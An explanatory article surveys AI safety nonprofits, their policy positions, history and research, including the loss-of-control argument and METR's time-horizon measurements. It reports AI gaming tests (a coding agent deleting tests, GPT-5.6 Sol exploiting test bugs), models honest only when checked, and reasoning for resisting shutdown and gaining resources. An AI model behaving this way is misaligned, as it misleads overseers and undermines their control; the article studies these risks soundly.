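# AI safety organisations that do not build frontier systems: their research, the rules they ask for and their influence

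## Which organisations these are

A small group of organisations study how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster. They do not build the most capable systems, and they ask governments to impose binding rules on the companies that do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and ControlAI are among the best known. Most of the group are small nonprofits in the United States or Britain. They disagree about many things, including whether governments should require AI companies to publish their safety plans or ban the most ambitious projects.

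A safety-only organisation, in the strict sense, researches the safety of advanced AI, does not train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to sell or deploy, and publicly supports binding rules, meaning laws or treaties that a company cannot choose to drop. Many organisations meet one or two of these criteria. The safety team inside an AI company, for example, does the research, but its employer sells the models. Few organisations clearly meet all three. An evaluator that does safety research and builds no frontier models, but takes no public position on legislation, still belongs in this group with that qualification.

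### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Some people compare it to an ordinary office worker and others to the best specialist in each profession, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. The difference matters for policy because someone can want to ban superintelligence without objecting to a chatbot or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

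Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, however competent it is. For example, a coding agent asked to make failing tests pass might delete the tests, even though it has the skill to fix the code. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. A misaligned system could cause one, but so could a perfectly obedient system used by someone who wants to make a weapon, so solving alignment would not remove all of the risk.

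Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is a rough measure of danger, because better methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists.

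### Nine organisations against the three tests

The staff figures in this table come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one. They are rough, and some are clearly too low.

| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Staff, 2025 estimate | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | US nonprofit | 5 | Little alignment research any more |
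| FLI | 2014 | Nonprofit | 10 | Mostly policy, outreach and grants |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | Centre at the University of California, Berkeley | 10 | Individuals, more than the centre, argue for rules |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018 | Nonprofit | 40 | Recommends rules through its researchers' papers |
| CAIS | 2022 | Nonprofit | 10 | Close fit |
| METR | 2023 | Nonprofit | 31 | Measures models, does little campaigning |
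| Apollo Research | 2023 | For-profit company since 2026 | 19 | Argues for testing standards; sells products |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Nonprofit | 10 | Campaigns, with little technical research |
| LawZero | 2025 | Nonprofit | 10 | Builds AI itself, as research |

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) comes closest to fitting this description without qualification. It does machine-learning research, and its lobbying affiliate co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. But CAIS's best-known text, its 2023 letter on extinction risk, doesn't ask for any rule. CAIS explained in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* that it meant the letter to establish a consensus about the danger, while FLI's earlier letter had demanded a particular policy, a pause in training.

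MIRI, a US tax-exempt charity (a 501(c)(3)) based in Berkeley, asks for stricter rules than almost any other organisation. It holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. Its status as a safety research organisation is more doubtful. After several changes of strategy, MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven full-time employees and a governance team, and said it continued to support only "a small amount" of technical alignment work in-house. The governance team does study technical questions, such as whether outsiders could monitor the computing hardware that frontier developers use. It seems reasonable to count this as safety research, and so to include MIRI. Under a narrower definition that covers only work on the models themselves, MIRI would be closer to the campaign groups.

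The same doubt applies even more to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). According to its *About us* page, its staff work mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking, so it pays for more research than it carries out. FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) opposes developing AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, including the concentration of power. In 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. FLI also does more ordinary regulatory work. Its *Policy work* page recommends widening the scope of the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems and extending the Act's ban on manipulation. ControlAI is more clearly a campaign group. It wants superintelligence prohibited, focuses on politicians and the public, and produces policy proposals rather than the kind of experiments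 CAIS runs.

METR and Apollo Research, by contrast, practise third-party evaluation, in which an outside body tests a company's model or safety practices. METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. It is known much more for measuring what models can do on their own than for taking sides on bills. Evaluators have a practical reason to be careful about taking sides, since they depend on companies for access to their models. Apollo does take public positions on how testing should work. In September 2026 it argued that meaningful external testing needs embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access equivalent to an employee's. Legislators could write this demand on companies into law, but Apollo was not backing a statute by arguing for it.

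Apollo also changed its legal form. It had been a nonprofit under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price assessed by an outside valuation firm, took money from investors, and set up a team to build monitoring tools for AI agents. Its founders reserved the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so for now there is one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo. Apollo still trains no frontier models, but some of the AI companies whose models it evaluates are now also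 potential customers for its products.

Other safety groups have done the same. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* reports that Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research, spun off its product Elicit as a public benefit corporation in September 2023, sold its intellectual property to the new company and transferred most of its staff there. Luthien, a very small group that works on controlling AI agents, has announced a similar conversion. Its charter also provides for a mission director, but the founders have postponed the appointment, and they hold shares with seven times the voting rights.

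The remaining three partly fit the definition. CHAI is a university centre, and its founder, Stuart Russell, argues for regulation as an individual scientist. GovAI started at Oxford and is now independent, and its papers recommend rules under their authors' names. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is harder to classify because it exists to build a "Scientist AI", meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It meets the definition as long as it builds this as research or as a safeguard and does not put a frontier model on the market. Bengio himself supports a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists him among the initial signatories of FLI's statement on superintelligence.

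### Their neighbours

Company safety teams do much of the same research, often with better access to the models. But if a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind reports that a model is dangerous, the employer decides what to do about it. The teams are also small compared with the rest of the business. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff and thought they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* reports that DeepSeek and xAI "basically don't have safety teams".

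Government institutes also test models, but they answer to ministers and cannot campaign for laws as independent groups can. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, formed the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Groups such as the AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London worry mainly about harms people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and worse conditions at work. They too build no frontier models and want binding rules, but they put different harms first, and each side has at times accused the other of distracting from the real problem. The division is not strict, though. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter on licensing AI to address "both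 present harms and emerging threats", according to its title on the institute's list of open letters.

### From one institute to a field

MIRI opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its three founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had concluded that such an AI's goals would be a problem, and most of the institute's research turned to this. Few other organisations worked on it for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. FLI followed in 2014, CHAI in 2016 and GovAI, at first part of Bostrom's institute, in 2018.

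The field began growing faster around 2020, and the growth became obvious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CAIS was founded that year, and METR, Apollo Research and ControlAI became separate organisations in 2023. The British and American governments also announced safety institutes in 2023. The University of Oxford closed the field's institute there in 2024. LawZero launched in June 2025, and Apollo became a company in January 2026.

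McAleese estimated that the whole AI safety field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom roughly 600 did technical work and 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. He found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. His technical list has 70 entries. His non-technical list has 45 entries and 489 people in one version of the post, and 49 entries and 500 people in another. He estimated from a fitted curve that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

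These numbers may be unreliable. The technical list contains Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese applied a single staff figure to every year of each organisation's existence, so the growth curve reflects new organisations but not hiring at existing ones. The totals of 400 and 1,100 also come from different lists, and part of the increase comes from groups that the 2022 estimate had missed.

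People who work at the organisations objected to the count in comments under the post. One from CHAI thought its figure of 10 should be nearer 18, pointed out that Chinese groups were largely absent, and suggested that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, who are fewer than the people working on AI safety. One from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said its figure of 25 was too high, because perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

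Published headcounts for FLI range from 10 to 62. McAleese gave it 10 people working on AI safety. Its *About us* page lists "20+" full-time staff, a note at the foot of its *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) gives "35+", and *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on the job site Built In, gives 62. Some of the difference might come from when the counts were made and how they treat contractors.

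The bigger problem is that the 1,100 figure includes many people outside the organisations covered in this account. In the version of the lists with 45 non-technical entries, about 110 people work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 135 work for government bodies. The remaining 850 or so include people at university laboratories, start-ups that sell security tools, and groups concerned with present harms. The figures for the nine organisations in the table add up to about 145. Even allowing for undercounting (MIRI's communications team alone is larger than the figure given for all of MIRI), these organisations probably employed a few hundred people at most in 2025.

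*AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* describes a newer count, an effort over several weeks in spring 2026 to list every organisation in the field, with headcounts and budgets. The work was for MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers and planned to publish the results later that year. The notes help explain why such counts are imprecise. One funder held senior positions at four organisations and could easily be counted four times, while the contractor who gathered the data was left out of it despite working for the field for weeks.

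## Why they do not build frontier systems

Lack of money does not fully explain why these organisations do not build frontier systems. They are a few hundred people on charitable budgets, which are too small to train a frontier model. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, far less than one frontier training run costs. But other people with the same fears have raised the money. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, intending it to put safety first, and it now sells some of the most capable models in the world.

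### The argument and the reply

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. Another frontier developer speeds up the race, because rivals respond to it, and a faster race leaves less time to make the systems safe.
2. A developer needs revenue to stay at the frontier, and revenue gives it reasons to play down dangers and resist rules.
3. Researchers can learn what they need to know about safety without leading in capability.
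4. So an organisation that exists for the sake of safety should not build frontier models.

An organisation could reasonably accept a faster AI race and a conflict of interest if building frontier models taught it something vital. The case against building them therefore depends largely on the claim that researchers can learn enough without doing so.

MIRI does not build frontier systems because it expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding, so a careful developer would be hardly safer than a careless one. MIRI's report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several futures, including one much like the present and one in which countries hold each other back by sabotage. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the one where governments build an "off switch" for AI development and then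 halt that development.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the opposite view. The company argued that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides to help a person judge. Anthropic also argued that researchers need to see how a method behaves as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it expected that only work on large models could prove it. Using someone else's finished model over the internet would not be enough, because researchers need the model in-house to study its internals or retrain it.

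In *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a forum discussion of a model release, one commenter summarised Anthropic's theory of influence as becoming a serious player in the industry so that rivals or legislators might adopt its safety practices. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to advocate a practical way for policymakers to manage AI risks across the industry.

Anthropic admitted that this involved a "difficult trade-off", since safety research might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. How bad the trade-off looks depends a lot on how hard alignment is. Anthropic thought alignment could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and that its own work would matter most if the difficulty was somewhere in between. If alignment was close to impossible, it said, the right course might be to halt AI progress and put everyone's effort into safety research. MIRI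 thinks the world is already in that situation. Anthropic also conceded that signs of it might be sudden and hard to spot, which is a problem for its plan to keep building until it sees them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighed the same arguments when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025. One objection was that people who want to restrain AI companies should work outside them, because the companies have strong incentives to resist. He agreed that restraint is extremely important, but argued that many proposals for it are ways of gaining time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to make the systems safe. He added that a company can itself promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation. He felt worse about the field when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he was "less sure than I'd like to be that Anthropic is net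 good".

### How the premises have held up

There is some direct evidence that developers react to each other. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his board in an email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", because he thought it would discourage similar releases and make it harder for newcomers to raise money. The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog in July 2026. It describes a plan, though, and Altman hoped that the release would keep other developers out of the race.

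Anthropic's record on avoiding a race is mixed. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT when Anthropic began deploying Claude in 2023, so Anthropic did not start the chatbot race. A year later, it was advertising Claude 3 as better than its rivals' models. One commenter in *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* thought that a small lead on selected tests, a year after GPT-4, would hardly speed up other developers. Another replied that the perception of a lead might matter more than the lead itself.

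*The Checklist*, a plan written from inside Anthropic, helps explain why a safety-minded developer finds it hard to slow down. The company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, so a failed training run or a missed breakthrough would damage that work too. On this reasoning, keeping up with competitors becomes a safety goal. The premise that such a developer speeds up the race seems right, but nobody has a good estimate of how much, because we can't observe how the last five years would have gone without Anthropic.

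The premise about revenue has proved more accurate than Anthropic's supporters might have hoped. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 essay, complained that the essay never discussed the incentives of founders, funders or employees, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Anthropic had also promised in the essay to publish commitments that it would build models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published them in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon released comparable policies. This is probably the clearest success for the idea that a leading company can set norms.

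In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would let less responsible developers take the lead. That reasoning may be sincere and even correct, but it is also what we would expect a developer to end up saying if the argument for abstaining is right. In 2024 Anthropic had also lobbied to remove pre-harm enforcement from SB 1047, the California bill that CAIS's affiliate co-sponsored.

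Individuals feel the pressure as well. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish freely about AI, though he needs the company's approval to publish about his work there. He still saw a risk that informal social pressure would affect what he said and that his salary or company shares would bias his views. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

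Some of the best evidence of what researchers can learn without frontier models comes from Anthropic, which builds them. In 2023 it planned to study deception by training the tendency into small models that were too weak to do harm, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious damage. Its early successes in interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes, came from small language models, and some of its staff had earlier worked on vision models. Companies have since published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of quite capable systems, so outsiders can examine the internals of those systems and retrain them too. But studying a small model cannot show whether a much larger one has begun to behave differently. Outside evaluators need access to the larger model to find that out, and only its developer can give it. Part of the field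 can therefore abstain from building frontier models, as long as somebody else builds them and gives outsiders access.

Developers get a hearing from governments and the public. When MIRI announced in 2026 that "the global conversation on AI has begun", it cited a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible industry slowdown. Insiders evidently get attention that a small nonprofit does not, although Coxon got it by resigning.

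### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI's founders first wanted to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped the assumption after he looked into what he called the "Friendly AI problem". From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities, especially the rationality community, a network of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom also worried about threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 it turned to mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason, and in 2017 to more engineering-heavy work on alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

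MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it changed its strategy again. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the change in a 2024 strategy update. MIRI's first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would use communication to support that objective, and research would probably be a lower priority than both.

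Bourgon wrote that MIRI changed its strategy partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. People had also started to listen. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon thought policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

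If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build the legal and technical means to impose one later. It did not want a permanent halt, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that people would first enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter humans. Other staff had different levels of hope in this very indirect approach.

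One staff member dissented in the update itself. They thought MIRI's long-run advantage still lay in research, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and companies' decision-makers would do more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why MIRI would not want to fund research on the problems a pause is for, since the benefit of a pause is that someone uses the extra time. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI still sponsored some of this research. The objection has force because MIRI's own plan needs somebody to solve alignment eventually. But MIRI could answer that the research does not help if it is finished after the AI it was supposed to make safe has been built.

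MIRI has since moved further in the same direction. Its projected 2026 budget allocated $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research, which includes most of its governance work as well as its remaining technical work. MIRI was unsure whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund this work. Its first fundraiser in six years had a target of $6 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. It raised just over $1.8 million, enough to secure the full match.

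MIRI, which once wrote theorems about ideal agents, planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help other people warn their own audiences. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a news digest published seven days a week that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will keep reading about extinction risk.

### Did the safety movement help to start the race?

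Some critics say that the people who warned about AGI also did much to bring it about. There are links with the companies, but they vary from case to case.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by MIRI under its earlier name. According to *DeepMind and Google*, his lecture was an "alibi", and he really wanted a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Thiel had also backed Yudkowsky, but Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* portrays him as a bitter opponent of the movement he once funded.

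The evidence about OpenAI comes mainly from Altman. In a post on 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman is well placed to describe his own motives, but Yudkowsky had been publicly attacking companies like his, and the post reads at least partly as a jab, so "more than anyone else" should probably not be taken literally. Yudkowsky has said that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

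The connection is much closer with Anthropic, because its founders worried about safety themselves. By Anthropic's own account, several of them worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with more computation and data, and then led the effort to train GPT-3. They did this partly for safety reasons, because they wanted AI systems that could read and write so that researchers could experiment with systems able to engage with human values. GPT-3 became one of the models that set off the present race.

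Some money from the AI safety movement has gone to companies that build frontier systems. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, which left his fund with about 1% of the company, and later in Anthropic's first round. Tallinn has said it is fair to criticise him for investing in what he fears, but argued that Anthropic would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He acknowledged that having investors known to care about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit.

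How much difference any of this made is conjecture, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Thiel might have met Hassabis some other way. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by several years, since Google had invented the underlying architecture and was slow to sell anything built on it. Defenders answer that without these companies the leading developers would be people who had never thought about the danger. The documents do show that spreading the idea that AGI would be enormously powerful attracted people who wanted to build it. This is a drawback of warning about AGI, and MIRI still has to account for it in its present strategy.

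### Safety research that makes AI more capable

An organisation that refuses to train frontier models can still speed up their development if its research makes other people's models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and others published a method for teaching a system a task whose goal is hard to write down. People repeatedly choose the better of two attempts by the system. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to get high scores from it.

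Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a safety motive, since an AI that learns from people's judgements has less need of a hand-written goal that might be wrong. But the same training makes a language model follow instructions, which makes it much easier to sell than one that merely continues a text. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, by which time Amodei was running Anthropic.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people in the field still argued over whether RLHF was "really" safety research, but said it was. Constitutional AI and much of the company's automated testing for harmful behaviour built on RLHF, and more honest models could help with alignment research. Anthropic also thought that if alignment work made products more valuable, other developers would have a reason to invest in it. Critics reply that companies would have trained their models to behave acceptably anyway,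 because customers and regulators would have demanded it.

The reply about later safety work seems sound but limited, and the commercial point supports the critics at least as much as it supports Anthropic. If a safety technique spreads because it makes models more valuable, it also gives companies more money and more reason to build the next model. Anthropic partly addressed this by keeping most of its research on pure capabilities unpublished, but that policy would not have applied to RLHF, which it classed as alignment work.

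## The argument for catastrophe and the evidence gathered for it

The case for not building frontier systems, and for binding rules, depends on the claim that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because somebody uses it to make a weapon, most worryingly a biological one. Loss of control is the more disputed risk because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

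### The loss-of-control argument

The argument has three steps and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot fix a system's goals precisely by training it, so a system that behaves well in training may still pursue something they did not intend.
2. Almost any goal gives a system that plans ahead a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. A sufficiently capable system could do both, even if people tried to stop it.
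4. So if developers build such a system with present methods, people may permanently lose control of it.

The system could cause people to die without being hostile to anyone, by putting the land and energy they depend on to other uses.

The first step in the argument follows from how developers make these systems. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, rather than writing its goals into code, and more than one set of goals can lead to the same scores. For example, a model that is always honest and one that is honest only when someone can check will get the same marks, because testers can only mark what they can check. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the next few years of AI, researchers at a company worry about this problem. In the passages reproduced in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they cannot settle the question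 because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its internals.

Hardly anyone thinks training produces exactly what developers intend, but people disagree about how far off the result would be. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2024 essay that the number of possible bad goals is little evidence of which goals training produces. By the same reasoning, neural networks should fail on any data they have not seen, and they usually don't. But in experiments on emergent misalignment, training models on one narrow fault made them behave badly much more widely, which suggests that bad behaviour can generalise too.

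The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the second step in 2008, before modern chatbots existed, and Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence. In Russell's well-known example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so even this trivial goal gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simplified decision problems, the best way to pursue most possible goals is to keep one's options open. Shutdown closes nearly all of those options. But the theorem applies to perfect planners, and Turner has since warned against using it to predict what trained models will do.

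The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted only part of this step. In 2024 he used decision theory to work out how a planner with randomly chosen desires would behave. He found that it would lean towards preserving those desires and keeping its choices open, but he found no general lean towards acquiring resources. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that people want to dominate because evolution gave them the drive, and that engineers needn't build it into a machine. His objection seems to miss the argument, which treats resources and survival as means to whatever else the system is pursuing and doesn't assume a drive to dominate.

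The third step is the hardest to test. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", think a system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and that organisations will want to see it work reliably on small matters before they trust it with large ones. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would understand those tests and pass them. This is consistent, but it means good behaviour could never count as evidence of safety, which makes the position difficult to refute.

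In 2021 Carlsmith, the philosopher who later joined Anthropic, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held. He multiplied these to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it far higher. The exercise is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive to deploy. Someone who gave it 95% and kept his other probabilities would more than double his 5% estimate.

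### METR's time horizon

Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence, so safety organisations test present models for some of the properties the argument requires. METR mostly studies capabilities, which bear on the third step of the argument. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists two connected aims: to assess the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI across the industry, and to find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to that loss of control.

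*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and security. One takes a person about three seconds and involves identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another takes about eight hours and involves writing a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. METR hired professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task.

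Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes the task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

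The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's first measured time horizons as 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The odds of success were therefore 1 to 1 on a 289-minute task and 4 to 1 on a 27-minute task. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling of task length cut the odds by about a third. An eight-hour task is about 0.73 of a doubling longer than 289 minutes. At the same rate, the odds of success on it are about 0.74 to 1, or a 43% chance.

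The shallow slope explains how the model could have nearly even chances of completing a full day's work and still fail one half-hour task in five. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability shrinks the horizon to about seven seconds. That figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them. But the figure illustrates Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% standard leaves out reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems.

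METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

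Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. With later models, the doubling time fell to about four months. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates mostly fell within the error ranges of the old ones.

The latest figures are much less precise. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with a notice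 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

The next result, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was even less usable. METR (2026) reported that the model exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted these cheating attempts. METR considered none of these values reliable.

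METR has responded by adding other kinds of task. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) chose five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own research. One is a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a broader update on the capabilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff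 found none useful.

### What a long horizon means

Statisticians have found problems with the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI systems than tasks which take 30 minutes. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small change in the success rate can also greatly change a horizon in this range, such as Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

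Nguyen and Fithian note that METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, but they do not dispute the exponential growth. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten anyone's survival. He objects that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample and that the tasks are contrived.

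METR has published much of the evidence for the second complaint. Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own software problems and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and that the models' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means something like two hours of a new hire's work. The models also did worse on "messier" tasks, although they improved on these at a similar rate.

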